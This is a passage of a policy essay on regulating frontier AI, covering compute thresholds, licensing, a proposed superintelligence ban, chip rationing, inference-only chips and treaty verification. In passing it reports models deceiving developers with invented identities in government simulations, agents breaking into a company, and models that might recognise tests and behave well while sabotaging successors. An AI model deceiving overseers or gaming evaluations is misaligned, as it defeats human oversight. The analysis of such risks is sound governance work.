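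Her argument is strong against a fixed compute threshold used as the only test of danger. It is weaker against a threshold used to decide which developers a regulator should look at first, because the most capable new models still tend to come from very large runs, even if later models match them with less compute. Legislators can also combine FLOP with other criteria. For example, the European Commission may designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model is not one. Anthropic's framework would have officials review the threshold every year and eventually replace it with one based on capabilities, because the company expects dangerous models to need less and less compute.

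If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2029. A regulator that lowered the licensing threshold to match would soon have to supervise universities and small companies, while one that didn't would miss models as capable as those it once considered dangerous. Licensing can delay the first dangerous model and make its developer more careful, but it can't stop equally capable models from eventually becoming common.

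The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different problem with training thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Models can solve harder problems by computing for longer when they answer, so a model whose training fell below the threshold could become as capable as one above it if its user paid for enough computing time.

Training FLOP do not include the computing used to run a model after training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a million tokens of reasoning from Llama 3.1 405B would take around 8 × 10^17 FLOP, or about one part in 47 million of its training total. A user can use a thousand times more computing on a problem without bringing the model measurably closer to a legal threshold.

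Cost limits how many copies someone can run at once if each step needs a million tokens, but it does little to prevent a single attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run through AISI's hardened network cost $168. A better remedy is to test each model with at least as much computing time as a determined attacker could afford, and to test it again when running it becomes cheaper. Counting reinforcement learning toward training compute, as SB 53 does, also helps because models learn to use long reasoning well at that stage.

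### Would licences protect the incumbents?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A company can benefit from strict rules if they hurt its rivals more. When Amodei published his June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The Decoder makes a similar point about OpenAI's call for mandatory testing, which could also shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for advocating regulation.

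The worry is reasonable, because compliance costs are usually a heavier burden for smaller firms. To use invented numbers, $20 million of testing and paperwork would add 5% to the cost of a $400 million model and 40% to that of a $50 million one. The financial thresholds in Anthropic's framework are meant to avoid this by exempting small companies, but any exemption that protects every newcomer will also leave out some dangerous models. A new company that raised $900 million, spent all of it on one frontier model and had no revenue would be exempt, although its model could be as dangerous as Anthropic's.

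Reducing the cost of compliance would be better than exempting a dangerous model. A government could pay for the tests itself, or charge fees according to revenue. Incumbents would then gain less from the rules.

Capture could also happen after the law passed, if companies could choose the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic's framework includes ratings for evaluators and a system for assigning them to companies, which would help if someone other than the companies controlled the assignments. The FAA, Amodei's chosen model for AI regulation, shows both the value of independent testing and what can happen when it is not independent enough. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019 before regulators grounded the aircraft.

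### Can a government be trusted with the power?

Regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate. Amodei accepts this and mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily, but he thinks the risks are now definite enough to justify specific rules. Regulators can also close part of the gap by hiring well and demanding access. The UK AISI's work is evidence that a government body can test models to a high standard, but even AISI underestimated how soon a model would defeat its hardest network. A licensing agency would make similar mistakes, so it would be safer to assume that the next model will be more capable than its experts expect.

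Abuse of power is harder to prevent. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the June order as a step in the right direction but called the discretion it gave to the NSA's director a "dangerous precedent", according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. He feared an administration could use the system against companies it was quarrelling with. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

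This is a strong objection to unlimited discretion, but it applies to voluntary arrangements too. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, asks whether officials might use their early access to impose unofficial requirements or extract concessions. A company pressured this way would probably find it hard to appeal, because it has received no official order. A law can require officials to give reasons, set deadlines and let a court review their decisions. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process for this reason, and his June proposal would limit the blocking power to the four named dangers.

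Those safeguards depend on evidence that a judge can examine. If the government blocks a training run because of a classified benchmark, a court may have to accept much of the government's case without checking it. A fixed FLOP threshold is a crude measure of danger, but it is public, and officials cannot easily use it to favor friends over opponents. It makes sense to use a FLOP threshold to decide who must be scrutinized, and to require published standards and reasons before anyone can stop a run. Classified tests could still supply part of the evidence if independent evaluators with security clearance were allowed to check it.

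## Proposals to pause, slow or ban training, and how they would be enforced

Under a licensing law, a developer can train as soon as it meets the regulator's conditions. Sanders and Casar would stop advanced training first and write the conditions afterwards. Other proposals would let training continue but limit the chips or the AI assistance that developers could use. Any of these rules would require someone to check how companies use their chips, and an agreement with China would require checks in each country that the other trusts.

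### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Under the House bill, an advanced AI system is generally one that took at least 10^25 operations to train, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. The count includes both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the rule by using chips that calculate with integers. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one.

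After the pause, a company would submit its plans to the department before developing a covered system and get final approval before deploying it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

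The threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's, so the pause would cover Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download that model's weights, and under the pause as described, a university group that fine-tuned it would be breaking the law. More seriously, OpenAI would not be allowed to retrain GPT-6 Astra to stay within the scope of its tasks, although such retraining is one of the main remedies for the behaviour AISI observed. The law would need an exception for changes that make a model safer, and someone else would have to approve those changes until the department was ready to do so.

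The ban on superintelligence is separate and permanent, and its definition changed in September. Sanders and Casar's summary from early that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The bill they later introduced instead covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains, according to a press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The change matters because one could plausibly argue that existing models already match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Both versions also cover any AI capable enough to disempower humanity, however narrow its other abilities.

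A regulator would still have trouble applying the newer definition. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that officials would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable. They would also have to decide which humans to compare a model with, because it can easily outperform the average adult at chemistry without outperforming a chemist.

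The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This ban could affect models already on sale. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers in AISI's simulations, and a strict official might count that as the capacity to deceive humans. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but how many it affected would depend on how the department tested for deception.

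Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and that their companies could lose permission to operate and forfeit intellectual property. The Standard adds that other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that an executive knew of a substantial risk that the model was illegal. The company's test results would often be the best evidence, which could tempt executives to avoid testing. The department's power to monitor models at every stage of development would help counter that temptation.

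The sponsors argue that they are only holding companies to their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their safeguards. This is a good reply to anyone who calls stopping extreme. But the companies promised to stop when a particular model became too dangerous, while the bill would stop every training run above 10^25 FLOP, whether or not the model was dangerous.

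Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would tell the new department and the State Department to seek one, but the pause would not depend on it. Whether China would overtake the United States depends mainly on how long the pause lasted, and the bill sets no limit. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but it was largely a merger of 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit new specialists, many from the companies subject to the pause. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by filling them and issuing weak rules. This seems the most serious flaw in the bill, because the length of the pause would depend on hiring and politics rather than evidence about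 safety.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027, and TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive it in the next one. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original supporter, wants it at the top of the Democratic agenda from the first day. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported the bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that usually end a Senate debate. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

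Democrats are also far from united behind a ban. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a milder bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. A bill like this has a better chance of passing than the ban, though Trahan may have to proceed without her Republican co-author.

Another bill, S. 4214, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed new laws on safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labour standards, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*. It covers sites used for AI at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled equipment. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the 2023 open letter among the reasons for the bill. Inspectors could enforce it easily, because a large building site is hard to hide. But companies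 could continue training in the data centres they already have and build new ones abroad.

### Rationing chips

The AI Futures Project's plan for pacing American companies has four options. The first is the complete stop already described, in which companies use all their chips to run existing models for customers. Lifland and colleagues regard it as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under one of the other three options.

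In the second option, a company must use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety work. A company with 100,000 chips would have to divide them like this:

| Use | Share | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Running models for outside customers | At least 70% | 70,000 |
| Published safety work | At least 25% | 25,000 |
| Everything else, including training more capable models | At most 5% | 5,000 |

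Suppose the company had planned to train its next model on 40,000 chips for three months. With 5,000 chips, the same run would take two years and leave none for experiments. But if the company's stock of chips tripled every year, its unrestricted 5% would grow to 45,000 chips after two years, enough to complete the run in less than three months. To keep the company at 5,000 unrestricted chips, the government would have to reduce the unrestricted share to just over 0.5%.

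Lifland and colleagues want the government to adjust the minimum shares when models improve too quickly or too slowly. It would measure capabilities with a combined score, such as Epoch AI's index of many tests. Some of the tests would stay private so that companies could not train models specifically to pass them. Outside auditors with extensive access would check how each company used its chips.

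The auditors would only have to check whether the company had published a project, not judge whether it was really about safety. But publication also gives everyone, including developers in China, any capability improvements the safety work produces. This is a real danger, because reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed partly as a safety technique and later helped make ChatGPT a success.

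Auditors would also need to examine the customers, because a company could sell computing to a friendly firm that did AI research on its behalf. The 70% would then go toward the work the rule was meant to limit. Lifland and colleagues' third option addresses this more directly by restricting which models may do AI research. They propose that the government choose either that option or the second.

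The fourth option is a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and each company would have to keep that risk below a maximum, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal because it rewards companies for making AI safer in whatever way works best. A company might accept a training method that needed ten times as much computing power if the resulting AI was easier to control, since its competitors would have the same incentive.

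The example limit of 1% a month is far too high, though. A company that stayed at that limit would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and five such companies with independent risks would together have a 45% chance. Matching the US benchmark for reactor core damage would require a monthly limit below 0.001%, and nobody can assess AI risk anywhere near that precisely.

Even a better number would depend on the assessors' judgement. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether the evidence supported one of Anthropic's risk assessments, and under this rule such a disagreement could decide whether a company had to stop. Lifland and colleagues accept that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse such a subjective standard more easily than a rule about chips. They call all four proposals tentative and say they spent most of a week on them. They believe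 the government could already make companies slow down with very little preparation. This is most plausible for the first option, because an auditor can tell whether a company is training anything more easily than whether it is training something too dangerous.

### A minimum age for models that do research

Amodei's speed limit and the AI Futures Project's third option would both impose a waiting period before a new model could be used to help develop more capable ones. Amodei's would last 60 to 90 days and the AI Futures Project's about nine months.

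The effect depends on how quickly AI can build its successor. If each model helped to build the next as soon as the rule allowed, the number produced in a year would depend on how long each took to build. The table shows that number for build times of 30 days and five days.

| Waiting period | Models a year at 30 days each | Models a year at 5 days each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 73 |
| 14 days | 8 | 19 |
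| 75 days | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Nine months | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The faster process produces six times as many models with no wait, but only about a third more with a 75-day wait. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI research accelerates sharply, which is when Amodei most wants a limit. Under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the faster process would produce 19 models a year.

A waiting period does not limit how much better each model is than the last. A company that could build only four models a year might put more chips and ideas into each. It could also keep using its older models, which may already do much of the research. If those models were good enough to automate nearly everything, progress could still be very fast.

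Enforcing the rule would require defining what counts as a new model. Developers often continue training a model that is already in use, and a company could claim that each change was too small to restart the waiting period. Counting from the last change to the weights would prevent this, but even a minor correction would then make a model unusable for months. A better rule might restart the waiting period only when a model's test scores have risen by more than a fixed amount since its last approved version. Embedded evaluators could then check which model wrote the code for each training run.

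The strongest objection to the proposal is that testers might not find out during the wait whether a model would sabotage its successors. If the model recognises their tests and behaves well in all of them, they will learn as little in 90 days as in 14. In that case the extra time is useful mainly for developing better tests, and 60 to 90 days may well be too short for that. Nine months would give researchers a much better chance, but at a greater cost to companies that had trained safe models.

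Amodei lists pacing the frontier and preventing full recursive self-improvement as separate principles. He is right to separate them, because a company with many chips and good human researchers could develop something dangerous without any help from AI. A waiting period would not restrain that company, but capability thresholds could if developers had to show particular safeguards before training a model beyond each one. However, a legislature would need an agreed measure of capability to write those thresholds into law.

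### OpenAI's limits and the problem of perplexity

OpenAI proposes perplexity, a model's average uncertainty about the next token, as a basis for such thresholds. To calculate it, a tester shows a model some text and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens,

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. A better model that gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5.

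Perplexity scores from two laboratories can differ even when their models predict equally well. For example, one laboratory's software might treat the word "unbelievable" as a single token, to which its model gives a probability of 1/8, for a perplexity of 8. Another laboratory's software might split the word into three tokens, each with a probability of 1/2. The probability of the whole word is again 1/8, but the perplexity is only 2. Testers can correct for this by measuring uncertainty per letter. Both models then have 3 bits over 12 letters, or a quarter of a bit per letter.

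Other differences are harder to correct. A model trained on the test text may predict it almost perfectly from memory, and a company may not know everything in its training data. Results also depend on the kind of text, since a model might be excellent at predicting computer code and mediocre at predicting poetry. Training a model to answer questions politely can make it worse at predicting ordinary text, so a company that measured perplexity before post-training would usually report a lower figure than one that measured it afterwards. An outside body would have to choose new text, keep it secret and test every model at the same stage.

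Companies normally want their models to score well, but if a low perplexity triggered expensive safety requirements, a company would have a reason to want a worse score. It could train a model to predict the test text badly without making it less useful or less dangerous. Testers would need access to the weights and to earlier versions of the model to catch this.

Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. OpenAI wants to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, but language models became better than people at predicting the next token years ago, well before they could carry out a long research project. A regulator can use a perplexity threshold to judge how far a model is beyond earlier models, but would need tests of things people are good at, such as planning or running an organisation, to compare it with people.

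Unlike the permanent limit that Sanders and Casar want, OpenAI's limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Society could then benefit from more powerful systems once developers knew how to control them. But whoever set the limits would be under pressure to keep raising them, because every company near the limit would gain from a higher one. OpenAI gives no figure for any threshold and names no body to enforce them, so its proposal does not yet restrict anyone. It says that society must decide how far superintelligence should go, and that companies should be willing never to build it if building it would mean losing human control. That principle is stronger than anything in the companies' safety frameworks.

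OpenAI's condition for passing the first threshold is more concrete. It requires that people can still monitor the model, which an evaluator could test by planting examples of misbehaviour in the model's records and counting how many the company's monitors catch. The result would be a better guide to whether to continue than the perplexity score.

### Building a pause into the chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities and institutes in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a pause of about ten years that would depend on a new kind of chip. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea to Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can only run finished models, for example to answer a user's question. People could keep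 using existing models, and even use them more, but training new ones would become impractical.

The same chips do both training and inference today because the two share much of their arithmetic. But training also has to work backwards through the network and change the weights, and an inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations this requires. Holliday says makers could also set the chips to run only approved models.

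The second restriction may be more important than the first. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time on inference, generating a model's attempts at tasks. A developer could generate these attempts on legal chips and update the weights on a small, hidden stock of older chips. This scheme would fail if the legal chips ran only approved models, because the developer could not load the updated weights back onto them.

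Governments could enforce the switch because a few companies control essential steps in making advanced chips. One company in the Netherlands makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits, and one company in Germany makes the mirrors those machines need. According to Fithian, China has come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own but still needs components from abroad. It can already build the second-best type of printing machine, so this advantage may not last the whole ten years.

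The chips that companies already own are a bigger problem. Governments would have to register nearly all of them and make sure nobody used them for training. Fithian thinks the records exist, because a business that buys ten million dollars' worth of equipment normally reports it to the tax authorities to reduce its taxes. Such records would help a government find chips that a company had hidden, but would be little use against a government that was hiding its own. Fithian answers that such a government would have to hide a great many chips. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

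An inference-only pause would also reduce the overhang. After ten years of making only inference chips, companies would have to build new training chips before they could resume training, so any restart would be gradual, even if researchers had found better methods during the pause.

The same feature makes the plan more harmful if it proves unnecessary. If researchers solved the main safety problems after three years, the world would still have few training chips and would need years to make more. Under the most generous assumption about AI's benefits, that it would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 7.6 percentage points to break even. That is about three quarters of the risk that the median AI researcher gave in 2024. Less generous assumptions would make the required reduction smaller.

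Fithian and Holliday designed the full plan for a world in which the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can confirm that the other is pausing too. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a time to encourage China to join. He thinks political will may be the hardest part, but expects it to change quickly if AI-assisted attacks start to cripple important infrastructure.

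### Checking compliance across borders

Anthropic has pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a coordinated slowdown. It said the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. Anthropic's sincerity would matter much less if inspectors could verify a slowdown.

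Limits on AI training would be harder to verify than limits on missiles in one respect, because a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model without any visible change. Inspectors would therefore have to know how many chips there are, where they are and what they are computing.

Several recent proposals combine these checks. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises the plan, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. Researchers must also work openly.

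A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, sets limits on training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how it would work. Countries would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. Equipment attached to the chips would detect forbidden training and attempted tampering. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to make sure they went only to monitored sites. People could keep using existing models freely, but if someone built a catastrophically dangerous one, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it.

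Recent American experience suggests that chips are hard to track after they are sold. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that officials investigated it for months before the Commerce Department put it on an export blacklist in November 2026. The department also had to write a new rule that month because Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in other countries. An inspector who counted only the chips in China would have missed those. Nvidia has since begun to require some foreign cloud companies to verify where their chips are, and a treaty could make that requirement universal.

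A count of chips has to be more complete to prevent a smaller training run. The table is based on the assumptions that each hidden chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and that a cheating developer has six months to complete the run.

| Training run | Hidden chips needed |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 160 |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 1,600 |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 16,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly Grok 4's total | About 80,000 |

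If a country had five million such chips and inspectors missed 1% of them, 50,000 would be unaccounted for. That would be too few to repeat the largest run in the table within six months, but more than enough to repeat any of the other three. Inspectors could therefore enforce a ban on runs larger than any before with a reasonably good count of chips, but they would need an almost perfect count to enforce a ban on runs above 10^25 FLOP.

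In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for proving what a chip computed. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of every training run, including its data and code. An inspector would collect snapshots from some of the chips and ask the developer to show which run had produced them. By repeating a short stretch of that run, the inspector could check that the recorded run produced those weights.

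Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a developer secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips for forbidden training, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling works only if the developer cannot alter the snapshots, and only for chips the inspectors know about. It also requires the developer to show a foreign inspector some of its most valuable secrets, or to trust a neutral laboratory with them.

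Tax records, export licences and the small number of chip factories already give governments a good starting point for a register, and a data centre with 100,000 chips uses too much electricity to go unnoticed for long. Fithian says that more precise tools, which would confirm what chips are doing, are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable. He thinks this is less of a problem than it sounds, because a violation large enough to advance the frontier would be conspicuous. That is probably true for a short pause beginning now, but much less certain for a long one.

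*Agreements Have a Clock* argues that the longer a pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could reach the frozen frontier, because computing power keeps growing even if both sides obey the pause in the meantime. Suppose a country could secretly divert enough chips to complete a forbidden run in a year, and the number of chips it could divert doubled every year. After one year of the pause the run would take six months, and after two years it would take three. If inspectors needed four months to discover the run, they could stop it in the first year but not in the third. An agreement is stable only while each side would have time to respond to the other's secret advance. Inference-only chips would help, since adding more of them would not speed up a secret training run.

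**Smaller and distributed training.** Developers could also escape enforcement by using fewer chips. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could match the results of a 10^25 FLOP run in six months with about 60 hidden chips instead of 1,600. The 60 chips could fit in a few cabinets.

Developers could also spread a training run over many sites. Chips in an ordinary run exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and normally sit in the same building. In newer methods, groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results, so slower connections are enough. A developer who needed 16,000 chips could then use a hundred sites with 160 chips each, none of which would use enough electricity to stand out. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on distributed training and on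 making AI more capable in general.

Restricting research is the most troubling part of the scheme, because inspectors would have to monitor research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that developers submit the code for their training runs, so that inspectors can look for new methods, and keep logs of their training data. Inspectors would also check that nobody was using an existing model to do forbidden research. But these checks apply only to monitored chips. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would need to find nearly all chips to be confident that nobody was using a model this way. A researcher can also improve an algorithm with a notebook and a small computer.

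A ban on large training runs would restrict a handful of companies, but a ban on research could restrict thousands of scientists and stop them from publishing their work, even though many of them would have no intention of building anything dangerous. A treaty could reduce this burden by lasting only a few years or by lowering its compute threshold as methods improved, though a falling threshold would eventually reach universities and small companies, as it would under licensing.

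### What governments have agreed

No government has accepted an international limit on training. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Later that week he hosted Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They planned another exchange by November. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

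A hotline between the United States and China would have been useful if the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese company, because Beijing might have mistaken the attack for a deliberate American operation. But a hotline gives neither side the right to count the other's chips or enter its data centres. According to Roll Call, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Inspections would be a much larger step than a hotline, because both countries use advanced chips for military work they would want to hide from each other.

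Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, has proposed a compact on AI for the group. The G20 includes the United States and China, as well as Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply important parts of the chip industry. The Netherlands takes part mainly through the European Union. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a member. A compact that relied on tracking chips from the factory would therefore need a separate arrangement there, and Beijing would have to tolerate it.
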